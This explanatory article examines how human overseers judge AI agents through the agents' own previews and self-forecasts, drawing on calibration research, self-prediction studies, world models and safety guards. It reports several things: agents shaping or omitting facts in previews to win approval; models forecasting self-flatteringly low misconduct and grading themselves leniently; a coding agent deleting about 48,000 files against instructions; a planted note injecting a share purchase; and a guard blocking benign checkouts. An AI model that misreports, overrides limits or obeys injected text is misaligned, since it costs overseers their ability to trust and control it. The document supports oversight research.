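# Overseeing an AI through its own forecasts

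## What does it mean to judge an AI by its own forecasts?

To judge an AI by its own forecasts is to allow, refuse or rate its behaviour based on what it says it will do or what it expects to happen. This kind of judgment arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending messages. An agent often asks a person for permission before taking an action with outside consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes this request as the main point where human judgment enters an agent's work. The person who answers seldom has time to retrace what the agent did, so they rely mostly on what the agent shows them, such as a list of the steps it plans to take or a statement of the expected result.

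Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out its shared drive. The agent picks the files to delete, then stops and shows the employee in charge one line, "412 unused files removed, no active project affected", with buttons to approve or refuse. The line is in the past tense, but the agent hasn't deleted anything yet. The employee is the overseer, the person who approves, rejects or rates what an AI system does. The line is a forecast, an AI system's statement about what it will do or what will happen as a result. It is also a preview, because the overseer sees it before deciding.

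The line contains two different claims. The overseer can check the number 412 at once by asking for the list, but "No active project affected" is a claim about what colleagues will need next week or next quarter, which no list can verify.

### From the drive to the decision

Several steps connect the drive to the outcome. The agent makes a forecast from its information, the overseer reads the forecast and forms a belief, and that belief informs a decision, which leads to the outcome.

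Suppose the agent has the folder names and each file's last-modified date. Nine of the 412 files are spreadsheets that look abandoned because nobody has edited them for two years, but a script reads them every quarter to produce the finance report. Such gaps in an agent's information are common. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate everyday software, points out that the facts an agent needs may be hidden, delayed or out of date.

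The forecast then describes 412 files in eight words. The overseer reads "unused" and concludes that nobody needs the files, but the agent only checked that nobody had changed them. The overseer's decision depends on that belief, on how much they stand to lose, and on how busy they are that day. The result depends on the state of the drive when the deletion runs, which may have changed since the agent wrote the preview. For example, a colleague may have opened one of the files.

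A case from September 2026 shows how much can go wrong at the start of the chain. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's account of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files from a live project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent mistook them for ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), puts the total at about 55,550 deleted files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. The developer had told the agent to leave the original working environment alone.

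If the agent had shown a preview first, it would presumably have misread the folders in the same way and said it was going to clear a test copy. An overseer who read the whole preview would have had no reason to refuse.

### Four kinds of forecast

Forecasts of this sort reach different readers at different times.

A plan preview lists the steps the system intends to take. For the shared drive, the steps might be to find files unchanged for a year, exclude the legal folder, and delete the rest. The overseer reads the plan before work starts and can object to the method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of requests to run individual commands. The gap is hard to interpret, since most single commands are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan merely because it is clumsy. Still, it suggests that people engage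 more with a plan than with repeated permission requests.

The line about 412 files is a consequence preview, which states or depicts the predicted result of an action. With a preview, the overseer doesn't have to deduce the result from the steps, which can take considerable work. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with raw invoice rows. No single step on the list looks forbidden. A preview stating that the auditor will receive raw invoice rows would expose the problem, provided the preview is true.

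A self-forecast is a model's prediction of how it would behave in a given situation, usually read by a safety tester deciding whether to release or restrict the model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) explain that self-forecasts are appealing because tests cover only a small part of what a deployed model will meet, and long tasks involving tools take a lot of work to stage. Asking the model whether it would delete files it was unsure about takes less work. Researchers can check some of these forecasts against the model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar, for instance, compare how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back with how often it predicted it would. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a smaller-scale version, a multiple-choice question about how a model's reply to a request for a joke will begin. The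 researchers find the right answer by sampling actual replies. Jokes are easy to sample, but an overseer can't sample deletions from a company's shared drive in the same way unless the company has a faithful copy of the drive to try them on.

The remaining kind is simulated behaviour that people rate during training. Here the forecast often comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. Raters might watch or read simulated cleanups of invented drives and mark the ones they prefer, and developers then train the agent towards the preferred behaviour. No real files are at risk during rating, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that a system trained on imagined experience can keep the biases of that experience after it stops consulting the world model. A flaw in the simulation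 can therefore carry over into every drive the agent later cleans, rather than spoiling a single decision as a flawed preview of the shared drive can.

### Why overseers rely on a forecast at all

If the company's drive keeps deleted files for thirty days, the overseer hardly needs a forecast before the agent deletes a spreadsheet, because anyone who misses it can restore it. Previews are worthwhile when nobody can undo the action. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends a visual preview and explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. Participants who wanted no interruptions while the agent searched files still wanted it to ask for approval before sending an email.

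Speed is another reason. In the September incident, the agent deleted nearly 470 live files a second. A person watching could not have stopped it partway through, so any human control had to come beforehand.

The amount of work also makes close review difficult. According to Anthropic, a developer faces dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figures are a rough guide. One line about 412 files takes a few seconds to read, but checking the files themselves might take a day, which would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

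Previews add delay. *Assistant or Actor?* notes that when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, the agent may also have to run ahead speculatively to have anything to show.

### A forecast is harder to check than a report

A report describes something that has already happened, so someone can check whether it is true. Agents' reports are often false. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often meet agents that claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. But a developer can find out by running the program, whereas the overseer of the shared drive has to decide before there is a result to check.

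According to InternetUA, the agent in the deletion incident promptly and plainly told the developer afterwards that it had broken something. The agent's report was accurate but came too late, because the deletion had also erased the stored history from which the developer could have recovered the files.

If the overseer refuses, the forecast may never be tested. The 412 files stay where they are, and nobody learns whether the cleanup would have harmed a project. A company that scores its agent's forecasts will therefore have scores only for actions its overseers approved, and overseers approve what looks safe. Even after an approved action, it may be unclear whether the forecast was right. The finance report might fail two months later without anyone connecting it to the cleanup, particularly if nobody kept a record. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues log or audit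 what their agents do.

### Wrong, miscalibrated, shaped

A preview can fail its reader in different ways, and the same line about 412 files can serve to illustrate each.

The preview is wrong if an active project loses something it needs, and the nine spreadsheets are such a loss. An agent can make this mistake in good faith and with sound reasoning, because going by last-changed dates is a sensible method that misses files a script only reads.

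A forecast is miscalibrated if it expresses the wrong degree of confidence. The line has no "probably" in it, so most readers will take it as near certainty. If forecasts like it are right in seven cleanups out of ten, the agent is overconfident every time it shows one, including the seven times when nothing goes wrong. An agent can also hedge too much. If it attaches "this may affect active projects" to every cleanup, however trivial, the warning doesn't help the overseer identify the risky ones.

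A shaped forecast is one skewed towards what earns approval, whether by intent or as a result of training. For example, the agent may have had the access log showing the quarterly script but left it out of the preview, or it may have written "unused" instead of the clumsier but more accurate "unchanged for a year". If overseers tend to approve short, reassuring previews and developers train the agent on those approvals, training will favour such previews even if nobody planned it. Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of skew in self-forecasts. Models gave a lower rate of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

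A preview can have one of these faults without the others. A shaped preview may turn out true, if the finance team happens to have retired its script the week before. A wrong preview may come from a well-calibrated agent that had given a 10% chance of trouble. The failed finance report can reveal a wrong preview, but miscalibration shows up only over many previews. Shaping may leave no trace in any single preview, so finding it requires comparing what the agent displayed with the information it had.

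### Putting a number on confidence

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Suppose the agent adds to its preview a 0.9 probability that the cleanup will affect no active project. The agent is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the cleanups to which it gives that probability affect no active project.

The Brier score measures how far off a probability was. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the agent gives 0.9 and a project does lose its files, the score is

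$$(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$$

and if all goes well it is $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. One score of 0.81 proves little, because a sound 0.9 forecast ought to fail one time in ten. The average over many forecasts is more telling. Take 100 cleanups of which 70 do no damage. An agent that gives 0.9 every time averages $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. One that gives 0.7 every time averages 0.21, so the overconfidence costs it something.

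The second agent is perfectly calibrated but not much use, because its forecasts don't help the overseer decide which 30 cleanups to refuse. Suppose another agent gives 0.9 to 60 of the cleanups, of which 54 go well, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 go well. It is just as well calibrated, its average score falls to 0.15, and the overseer can now tell which cleanups are riskier. But if the overseer sensibly refuses those 40, the company never finds out whether 0.4 was the right number for them.

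People can be scored the same way. Hossain and colleagues asked the reviewers in their experiment how confident they were in their decisions, and calculated Brier scores for them too.

### What the overseer does with the preview

Reliance means acting on an aid's output without checking it independently. The overseer who reads the line about 412 files and clicks approve is relying on it. This can be reasonable if the previews are nearly always right and losing a file means redoing an hour's work, because checking every preview would take more time than it saves.

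Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as when the overseer approves because the preview wrongly states that no active project is affected. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, as could have happened if the preview had read only "412 files removed" and the overseer had assumed there was nothing to worry about because it didn't mention projects.

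*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that medical students made both omission and commission errors in an experiment with prescribing software. They missed dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared, and acted on alerts that were false. The distinction matters for previews because an agent can mislead without saying anything false. If the agent leaves the awkward part out of a preview, the overseer may make an omission error, and will find nothing untrue when rereading the preview later.

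### Evidence from the party under judgment

A preview informs an overseer only to the extent that a harmful cleanup would have produced a different preview. If the agent would have shown "no active project affected" in either case, that line is not evidence that the cleanup is safe, even if it happens to be accurate. The source of the forecast matters because the misreading that leads the agent to pick the wrong files also leads it to describe them as unused, so the action and its preview fail together. Wang and colleagues make the general point that the value of a world model as evidence about another system depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of that system. If the predicting and acting models share internal representations and data, one defect can disable both.

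The problem gets worse when the agent chooses between options. Wang and colleagues describe how a planner that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome will favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the agent considers ten ways of clearing the drive, and its estimates err at random in both directions. The option that looks best is more likely than the others to be one where the agent overlooked something. So the previews the overseer sees can be too optimistic on average even if the agent's estimates as a whole are not.

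Some direct evidence suggests that models go easy on themselves, though it comes from grading finished work rather than forecasts. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) had four models grade records of agents' behaviour, including their own. Three of the four put their own rate of misconduct 2.5 to 5 percentage points below the other judges' median verdict, a modest effect. Judges can also lose their independence. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that if one evaluator drives a system's training and also reports the final results, the system will probably learn to satisfy that evaluator's biases. It recommends using a different judge for the final report.

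Independence has two parts, and a remedy may supply only one of them. One part is a separate source of information. Hossain and colleagues build their approval screen from a trusted record of what the agent did and which files it drew on, and their monitor never reads the agent's own account. For the shared drive, a separate program could do the same by reading the server's access log and finding the quarterly script. A second copy of the same agent, looking at the same last-changed dates, would add very little.

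The other part is having no stake in the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) analyses a design in which a separate predictor estimates the harm an action would do, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the aim of training such a predictor, which is that it can forecast how an action would change the world but does not improve its training score by bringing that change about. Such a predictor has less reason to slant its forecasts, but it could still be wrong about the spreadsheets if nobody gave it the access log.

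It may still be worth asking the agent, because an outsider may be independent but badly informed. The agent has looked through the folders, and no one else can see its plan for them until it writes the plan down. How far that advantage extends from the files to the agent's own future behaviour depends on whether models can predict themselves better than an outsider can.

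## How accurately do AI systems forecast what they will do?

If a model has self-knowledge, it should predict its own behaviour better than someone who never consulted it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in 2026 and found that predictions made without consulting the model were usually as good as its own or better. They used twelve set-ups: six small and mid-sized models, plus three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that they ran both with and without a short stretch of reasoning. They measured how each set-up behaved and asked it to predict the measurements.

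### Asking a model about itself

The behaviour came from nine evaluations. Three use exam questions and measure how often the model answers correctly, how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects, and how often it picks an option it believes is wrong because that option carries more points. One tests whether decisions about loans or parole change with the applicant's demographics, and another tests whether the model lies when its instructions push it to. The remaining four give the model tools or a role to play. One of these tests whether the model uses a forbidden tool under mounting pressure, and another tests whether it resorts to blackmail in a staged company scenario. The last two are set at an airline help desk, where a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid, and measure how often the model breaks the rules and how often it passes the customer to a human.

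Each evaluation splits into conditions. For dropped answers, each condition is an exam subject, and the model predicts how often it would give way in that subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. A model can therefore misjudge how often it gives way overall and still score well, provided it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives way more. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did by predicting that it would never give way.

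The table lists nine of the fifteen prediction methods that Blandfort and Pawar compared, with correlations averaged over models and evaluations.

| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model choosing which of two situations would tempt it more | +0.22 |
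| The model on itself, after seeing its own results in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model, after seeing those same results | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, with no questions asked | +0.53 |

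A correlation of +0.24 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, compared with 28% for +0.53. More information improves forecasts of what a model will do, but it helps an outsider at least as much as the model itself.

The +0.53 partly reflects how alike the models are. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, one model's results will predict another's, and there is little specific to each model left to predict. Only an estimated 4% or so of the reliable variation in exam accuracy is specific to the model. For rule-breaking at the airline desk the figure is about 97%, so self-knowledge would be most useful there. Other models' behaviour didn't help predict a model's rule-breaking (−0.09), but the models' own predictions reached only +0.11, even though they were shown the opening of each case. That figure is based on seven conditions per model, and the model had to predict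 a long conversation from its opening, so the low score could reflect poor self-knowledge or the difficulty of the forecast. An overseer reading a plan preview has much the same difficulty in predicting what will follow.

### What the controls rule out

Measured rates that are too noisy for anyone to predict could lower the correlation. The researchers therefore estimated how well a perfect predictor would do given the noise, and dropped the cases where noise outweighed signal. In the remaining cases, models that saw the exact items typically reached about 27% of that maximum. The models gave nearly the same answers when questioned repeatedly, so they were not answering at random.

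The models' answers may have accurately described situations other than the ones tested. To check, the researchers had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and tested each model in them. If this explanation were right, the answers should have matched behavior in the new scenarios better than in the original tests. They did for demographic bias, but not for the other evaluations checked.

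Models might also know how they will behave but misreport it. Survey researchers reduce this problem by asking respondents how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. They then estimate the answer to an embarrassing item by comparing the totals for lists with and without it. When six smaller models were tested this way on four evaluations, the estimated answers had zero correlation with behaviour. This makes simple embarrassment a less likely explanation for inaccurate forecasts, though Blandfort and Pawar concede that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

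The controls that matter most for an overseer hold the information fixed and change who the question is about. Models that saw the exact items were no less accurate when asked about AI agents in general than when asked about themselves. The researchers also scored each model's answers against every other model's behaviour. A model with insight into itself should fit its own behaviour best, but the answers fit only slightly better, at +0.27 against +0.25 for other models. When the smaller models could read one another's records, a model predicted no better from its own past results than from another model's. This suggests that the useful information was in the record and that having produced it gave no advantage.

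When the models were given the exact items, their answers still added a little (+0.12) to what other models' behaviour already predicted, mostly for demographic bias and dropped answers. Careful reading of the items could produce the same effect without any self-knowledge. An early hint of self-knowledge about exam accuracy and forbidden tools disappeared in the final data. The researchers wrote down thirteen expectations before scoring that data, so they were not simply picking results that suited them. Nine expectations held, one held in part and three failed.

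The larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. Their direct self-reports beat those of the smaller models by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. They read the test items somewhat better when allowed to reason, but their predictions about AI agents in general also improved.

An agent that says it would never delete a file it was unsure about is mostly telling the overseer how AI assistants tend to behave. The overseer would learn more about this agent from its record, or from measurements of a similar model.

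### Errors that flatter

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general does change the level of its prediction. Across the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models working from a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points below the one they predicted for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction, so the gap is more than a habit of giving low numbers.

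The gap between forecast and actual behaviour could be much larger. On the forbidden-tool test, models almost always forecast zero use of the tool, but those that used it at all did so in roughly 42% of runs.

Forecasts were worse when the question spelled out the misconduct. Asked in general terms about the exam with points attached, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would pursue the points 75% of the time. Its prediction fell to zero when the question described the behaviour as picking a wrong answer for points. Overseers may therefore learn less by asking about misconduct explicitly than by asking in neutral terms. Asking about "a capable AI agent" instead of about the model itself removes most of the self-flattering bias without reducing accuracy. On the forbidden-tool test, however, the forecast from that question was still 35 percentage points too low when the model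 was asked from a description. Training on human approval is one possible cause of the bias.

### Predicting its own success

Often the overseer wants to know whether the agent will succeed at a task. The closest test in Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their exam accuracy by subject. When models saw only a description of the exam, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was +0.06. When they saw the questions, it rose to +0.43, the highest this method reached on any of the nine evaluations, but predicting from other models' actual scores gave +0.83. Models also overestimated their accuracy by about 7 percentage points when they could see the questions and underestimated it by 8 when they couldn't.

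In a side experiment, six smaller models predicted one another's marks, with each model identified by name. Llama 3.3's predictions of its own strong and weak subjects had a correlation of +0.07 with its actual results. The other five models all predicted them better, with correlations between +0.29 and +0.50.

It is hard for a model to predict whether it will succeed, because success depends on the answer key as well as on the model. A model that detected an error in its answer would usually give a different one, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones it cannot detect. The agent on the shared drive would likewise judge its cleanup using the same mistaken belief that makes the cleanup go wrong.

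The nine evaluations also don't require an agent to estimate its chance of finishing a long job, where a missing permission or a locked file can make a sound plan fail. An agent partway through such a job has more information to base a forecast on than a model taking an exam, but it can also fail in more ways.

### Training a model to report on itself

The results above are for models as their developers released them. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models to predict their own behavior. That year, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own replies and interpreted the results as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can know things about itself that outsiders cannot. Later results are more mixed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports that a model trained to predict itself is not always more accurate than another model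 predicting it.

In that work, researchers instead added a role to the chat model Qwen3.6-27B, which normally handles text in a few roles such as user and assistant. The new role, an observer, answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer and the assistant are the same network, so the observer can draw on the assistant's activations (the internal numbers the network computes while processing text) as well as on the words. The assistant never sees the questions. Because the roles are separate, developers can reward the observer for accuracy alone while still training the assistant to help.

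Training had two stages. In the first, the observer learned from pairs of questions and answers. Half the questions were about what the assistant would do with a prompt it had not answered yet, and the researchers based the correct answers on five sampled replies. The other half were about finished replies written under a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, which the observer had to infer. In the second stage, the observer could reason before answering. It estimated the probability that the assistant would behave in a certain way if someone edited the prompt, and was rewarded using a Brier score that compared this estimate with how often the assistant did so. It also answered multiple-choice questions about the coming reply, with wrong options taken from four other models' replies to the same prompt.

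The main result is a mean AUROC of 0.907. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen transcript with the misbehaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. An observer that put the chance of misbehaviour at 0.9 for every bad transcript and 0.8 for every good one would score a perfect 1, but an overseer who took the 0.8 at face value would stop almost everything.

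For comparison, asking the assistant itself scored 0.776, an outside model reading the transcript scored 0.828, and a version of the assistant trained for honesty scored 0.864. But the tests mostly concern text that the assistant has already written, such as whether it claimed to have run code that it never ran, or sided with the user only because the user had stated an opinion. Two parts are closer to forecasting. In one, the observer judges a coding agent's proposed command before it runs, though there are only 40 such cases. In the other, the assistant has estimated the number of black spots on all the world's giraffes, and the observer must judge which way the estimate would have moved if a donation to a bad cause had depended on it.

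The headline score of 0.907 comes from answers given without reasoning, and it overstates the effect of the Brier-scored training stage. When the observer reasoned and stated a probability, this stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 of a much larger outside model that was given only the transcript.

The researchers tested prediction separately, with 489 multiple-choice questions about a reply that had not yet been written: its topic, its opening words, how definite it would be, the example it would name and its format. The observer got 63% right. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model by reading its activations, got 71%, though it may have had an advantage because the researchers who built it also produced the test questions. Asking the untrained assistant gave 58%, and the large outside model got 48%. The questions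 also covered modest things, such as whether a reply would open with a joke's set-up line, so the scores are limited evidence of how well these methods could forecast whether an agent will touch the legal folder.

### Why the findings differ

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested the value of shared weights by training two larger models on the observer's data. Without access to the assistant's activations, they scored 0.684 and 0.647 on the transcript tests, far below the observer's 0.907. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of shared weights, because an outside model with none of this training had scored 0.828. The training seems to have suited the two larger models badly, so the gap between 0.907 and 0.828 may be the fairer measure. Even this smaller gap seems to contradict the finding that models have no special knowledge of themselves.

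Part of the explanation is that only one set of models had training. Developers don't normally reward a model for describing itself correctly, so there is little reason for it to learn how. But training doesn't fully explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the approach of Binder and colleagues on four models, training them with 30,000 questions about single replies, such as what the second word would be. Llama 3.3 70B went from 46% to 74% correct on new questions of this kind, but its correlation on the broader question of how it tends to behave only went from +0.18 to +0.19.

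What the model has to predict therefore seems to matter more. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model about to answer a prompt already holds much of the coming reply in its activations, and that training only has to connect a report to it. But a tendency, such as how often a model gives way, is a fact about hundreds of conversations together, so no single pass through the network contains it. The observer answers questions about one prompt or transcript at a time, and shared weights should help with those.

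The results for the untrained assistant fit this account. Its largest lead over the large outside model was in naming the specific example its reply would use (62% to 35%), and it was barely ahead on format (39% to 38%). This suggests that the assistant has some access to the content of its next reply, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single model and a few hundred questions.

Training that does target tendencies can also change them. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the behaviour changed, so a model could end up describing how it used to behave. Retraining on fresh records would change the behaviour again, though in one of the four models, Gemma 4 31B, it barely moved, and a single round brought the model's description close to a stable match. The observer's designers limited this drift by interleaving training steps that pulled the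 assistant back towards its original replies. Some drift remained, but it had a benefit, as the score for questioning the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892 after retraining.

For the shared drive, this suggests asking the agent about its next step, such as which files it will delete now, because it may already have worked that out. It won't have worked out how often it deletes things people need, and the company can learn that better from its own logs.

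### Predicting the next screen

The line about 412 files also forecasts an effect on the drive, which requires the agent to know about more than itself. Researchers study forecasts of effects with world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a predictor, which forecasts a single step, from a simulator, which chains steps into a longer run that follows the rules of the setting. The difference matters because errors accumulate. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a run of twenty steps has about a 36% chance of being entirely right.

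*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu et al., 2026) presents a system that predicts how the screen will change in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, given a screenshot and a proposed action such as clicking "Protect Workbook". A language model first describes what will change, for instance that a menu will open, and an image model then edits the screenshot to match. This split makes sense because most of the screen stays the same after a click, so a system that redrew every pixel would mostly reproduce what was already there. The training data were recorded clicks, with descriptions by GPT-5 of how each click changed the screen.

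The written forecasts scored 0.69 out of 1 for accuracy, up from 0.60 before training. GPT-5 wrote the reference descriptions and marked the forecasts against them, so the figure may be too high. To test more practically whether a forecast could replace the real next screen, the researchers showed an agent one or the other and asked for its next action. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action in both cases 56% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 47% of the time.

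Agents that previewed their options in this way did slightly better at office tasks. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.456 to 0.472 with predicted screenshots. Adding the written forecast to the screenshots lowered the score for all four agents tested, and two of them scored lower than they had with no forecast. Guan and colleagues suspect that the text and the screenshots sometimes contradicted each other and the agents had no good way to choose between them.

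Other developers use the forecast as a safety check. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for phone agents that first screens the user's request. Then, before the phone carries out each proposed tap, the guard predicts in words what the tap will do and labels it safe or unsafe. In one case, a note on the phone contained a planted instruction to buy 100 NVIDIA shares. The guard stopped the agent when it tried to open the trading app.

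The guard correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen. People got 83% right, GPT-5.1 got 73%, and the guard's underlying model got 70% before its extra training. Random guessing would get about half right, so the guard still makes many errors for predictions about a single tap.

Better prediction did not necessarily improve judgment of risk. A sister model trained only to predict screens scored slightly higher on prediction than the untrained version (71% against 70%) but was worse at spotting dangerous runs. Its F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, was 0.59, compared with 0.67 for the untrained version. The full guard reached 0.72 after training on examples of risk.

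With the guard, a GPT-5.1 agent carried out fewer high-risk tasks (about 13%, down from 37%), but it also completed fewer low-risk ones (about 65%, down from 92%). These figures are calculated from the summary scores that Yu and colleagues published. Their training data may explain some of the drop in low-risk tasks. In one example, the user asks for a white T-shirt from Amazon, and the label marks the tap on the checkout button as unsafe. The forecast that the payment page will open is correct, but the guard's conclusion that the tap is unsafe is the problem.

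### Capable agents can be poor forecasters

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an agent's track record shows how reliable its previews are. The researchers trained copies of one small model to predict what a text-based game would show after each action in household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. One copy was rewarded for matching what really happened, another for matching text from an unrelated moment in the game, and a third by coin toss.

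| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Real outcomes | 57% | 37% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27% | 35% |
| Coin toss | 53% | 30% |

The copy trained on mismatched outcomes became three times as successful, while its forecasts got much worse. Che and colleagues observed that all the trained copies weighed more alternatives and spent less time stuck in loops, which may be why they improved. In one run, the mismatched copy reasoned that the microwave would not heat the apple, tried it anyway, and completed the task. An overseer who judged that agent by its results would rate it highly, but would be wrong to trust its forecast about the microwave.

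The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model in a toy setting, and correct targets gave a slight advantage on the first attempt. Still, it shows that a model's skill at acting can differ from its skill at forecasting, so a company would need to score its agent's forecasts separately from its work.

### What the screen leaves out

Some forecasts fail however good the forecaster is, because the forecaster can't see the information that decides the outcome. For example, two phones might have the same note open with the cursor in the same place, but an address copied on one and a password on the other. Tapping "paste" will produce different results, but no one could tell from the screens which phone will paste which.

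*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) uses 800 pairs of situations from real Android apps to test what it calls state aliasing. The two situations in each pair have the same current screen and next action but different correct next screens, because of a difference the current screen doesn't show. That difference may be what is on the clipboard, whether a file has moved, the order of items in a list, or how long a timer has left.

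A forecaster that sees only the screen and the action has to give both halves of a pair the same forecast. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the true chances of each possible next screen in the two situations, which are equally common, and let $q$ be the shared forecast. The average penalty for using $q$ in place of the true chances is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D(P_A \,\|\, q) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(P_B \,\|\, q)$$

where $D$ measures the extra surprise, in bits, from expecting $q$ when the truth is something else. The best choice of $q$ is the average of $P_A$ and $P_B$, and even then the penalty stays above zero whenever the two differ. For the two phones, the best forecast is a 50% chance of each result. It costs one bit every time, or 0.25 on the Brier score, and no improvement in the model can lower that without more information. A world model that draws a single next screen cannot even express the 50%. It shows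 the address or the password, and looks equally sure of itself either way.

The two world models tested never got both halves of a pair right when they had only the screen and the action. When they also had the full record of earlier steps, they solved 51% and 46% of the clipboard pairs, but at most 14% of any other kind. The record contained the fact they needed, but they mostly failed to use it. When told the hidden fact directly, they solved between 84% and 100% of pairs, depending on the kind. The researchers then trained a small model to read the record and write down the relevant fact, such as what the clipboard holds. With that note, the world models solved about 80% of pairs.

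The researchers built every pair to be ambiguous, so the 0% applies to cases where hidden state matters and doesn't measure how common those cases are. On a general set of phone tasks, the note made less difference. GPT-5.4 completed 58.6% of them with a world model's help, and 60.3% when the world model also had the note.

This remedy works when the missing fact appeared in the agent's own history. In the phone example, the agent itself had copied the text. In the shared drive example, the agent had never encountered the quarterly script, so rereading its earlier steps would not reveal it. The agent would need some reason to check the access log.

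## How much must a forecast reveal before it helps the overseer?

An agent that never opens the access log will miss the quarterly script, but its previews may still expose other harms, such as a deletion that would empty a folder a colleague is working in. Whether an incomplete preview is better for the overseer than none depends on how many harms it exposes and on what the overseer does when the preview shows no harm. A simple model with illustrative numbers helps separate these two factors.

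### The catch rate with and without a preview

Call an action harmful if the overseer would refuse it on knowing its full consequences. The model needs four numbers:

- $u$, the share of harmful actions the overseer catches unaided (0.6 here)
- $c$, the share caught when the preview shows the harm (0.95)
- $m$, the share caught when the preview doesn't show the harm (0.2)
- $q$, the revealing rate, which is the share of harmful actions whose preview shows the harm

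The value of $c$ is below 1 because people sometimes approve without reading. The value of $m$ is below $u$ on the assumption that an overseer who has just read "no active project affected" looks less hard for trouble. With a preview, the overseer's catch rate is

$$qc + (1-q)m$$

and the preview helps only if this exceeds $u$, which means

$$q > \frac{u-m}{c-m}$$

With these numbers the threshold is 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

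| | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| No preview | 12 | 8 |
| Preview with $q = 0.8$ | 16 | 4 |
| Preview with $q = 0.3$ | 8.5 | 11.5 |

At $q = 0.3$ the preview shows 6 of the 20 harms. The overseer catches 5.7 of those, 2.1 more than the 3.6 they would have caught unaided. But they catch only 2.8 of the 14 harms the preview leaves out, 5.6 fewer than the 8.4 they would have caught unaided.

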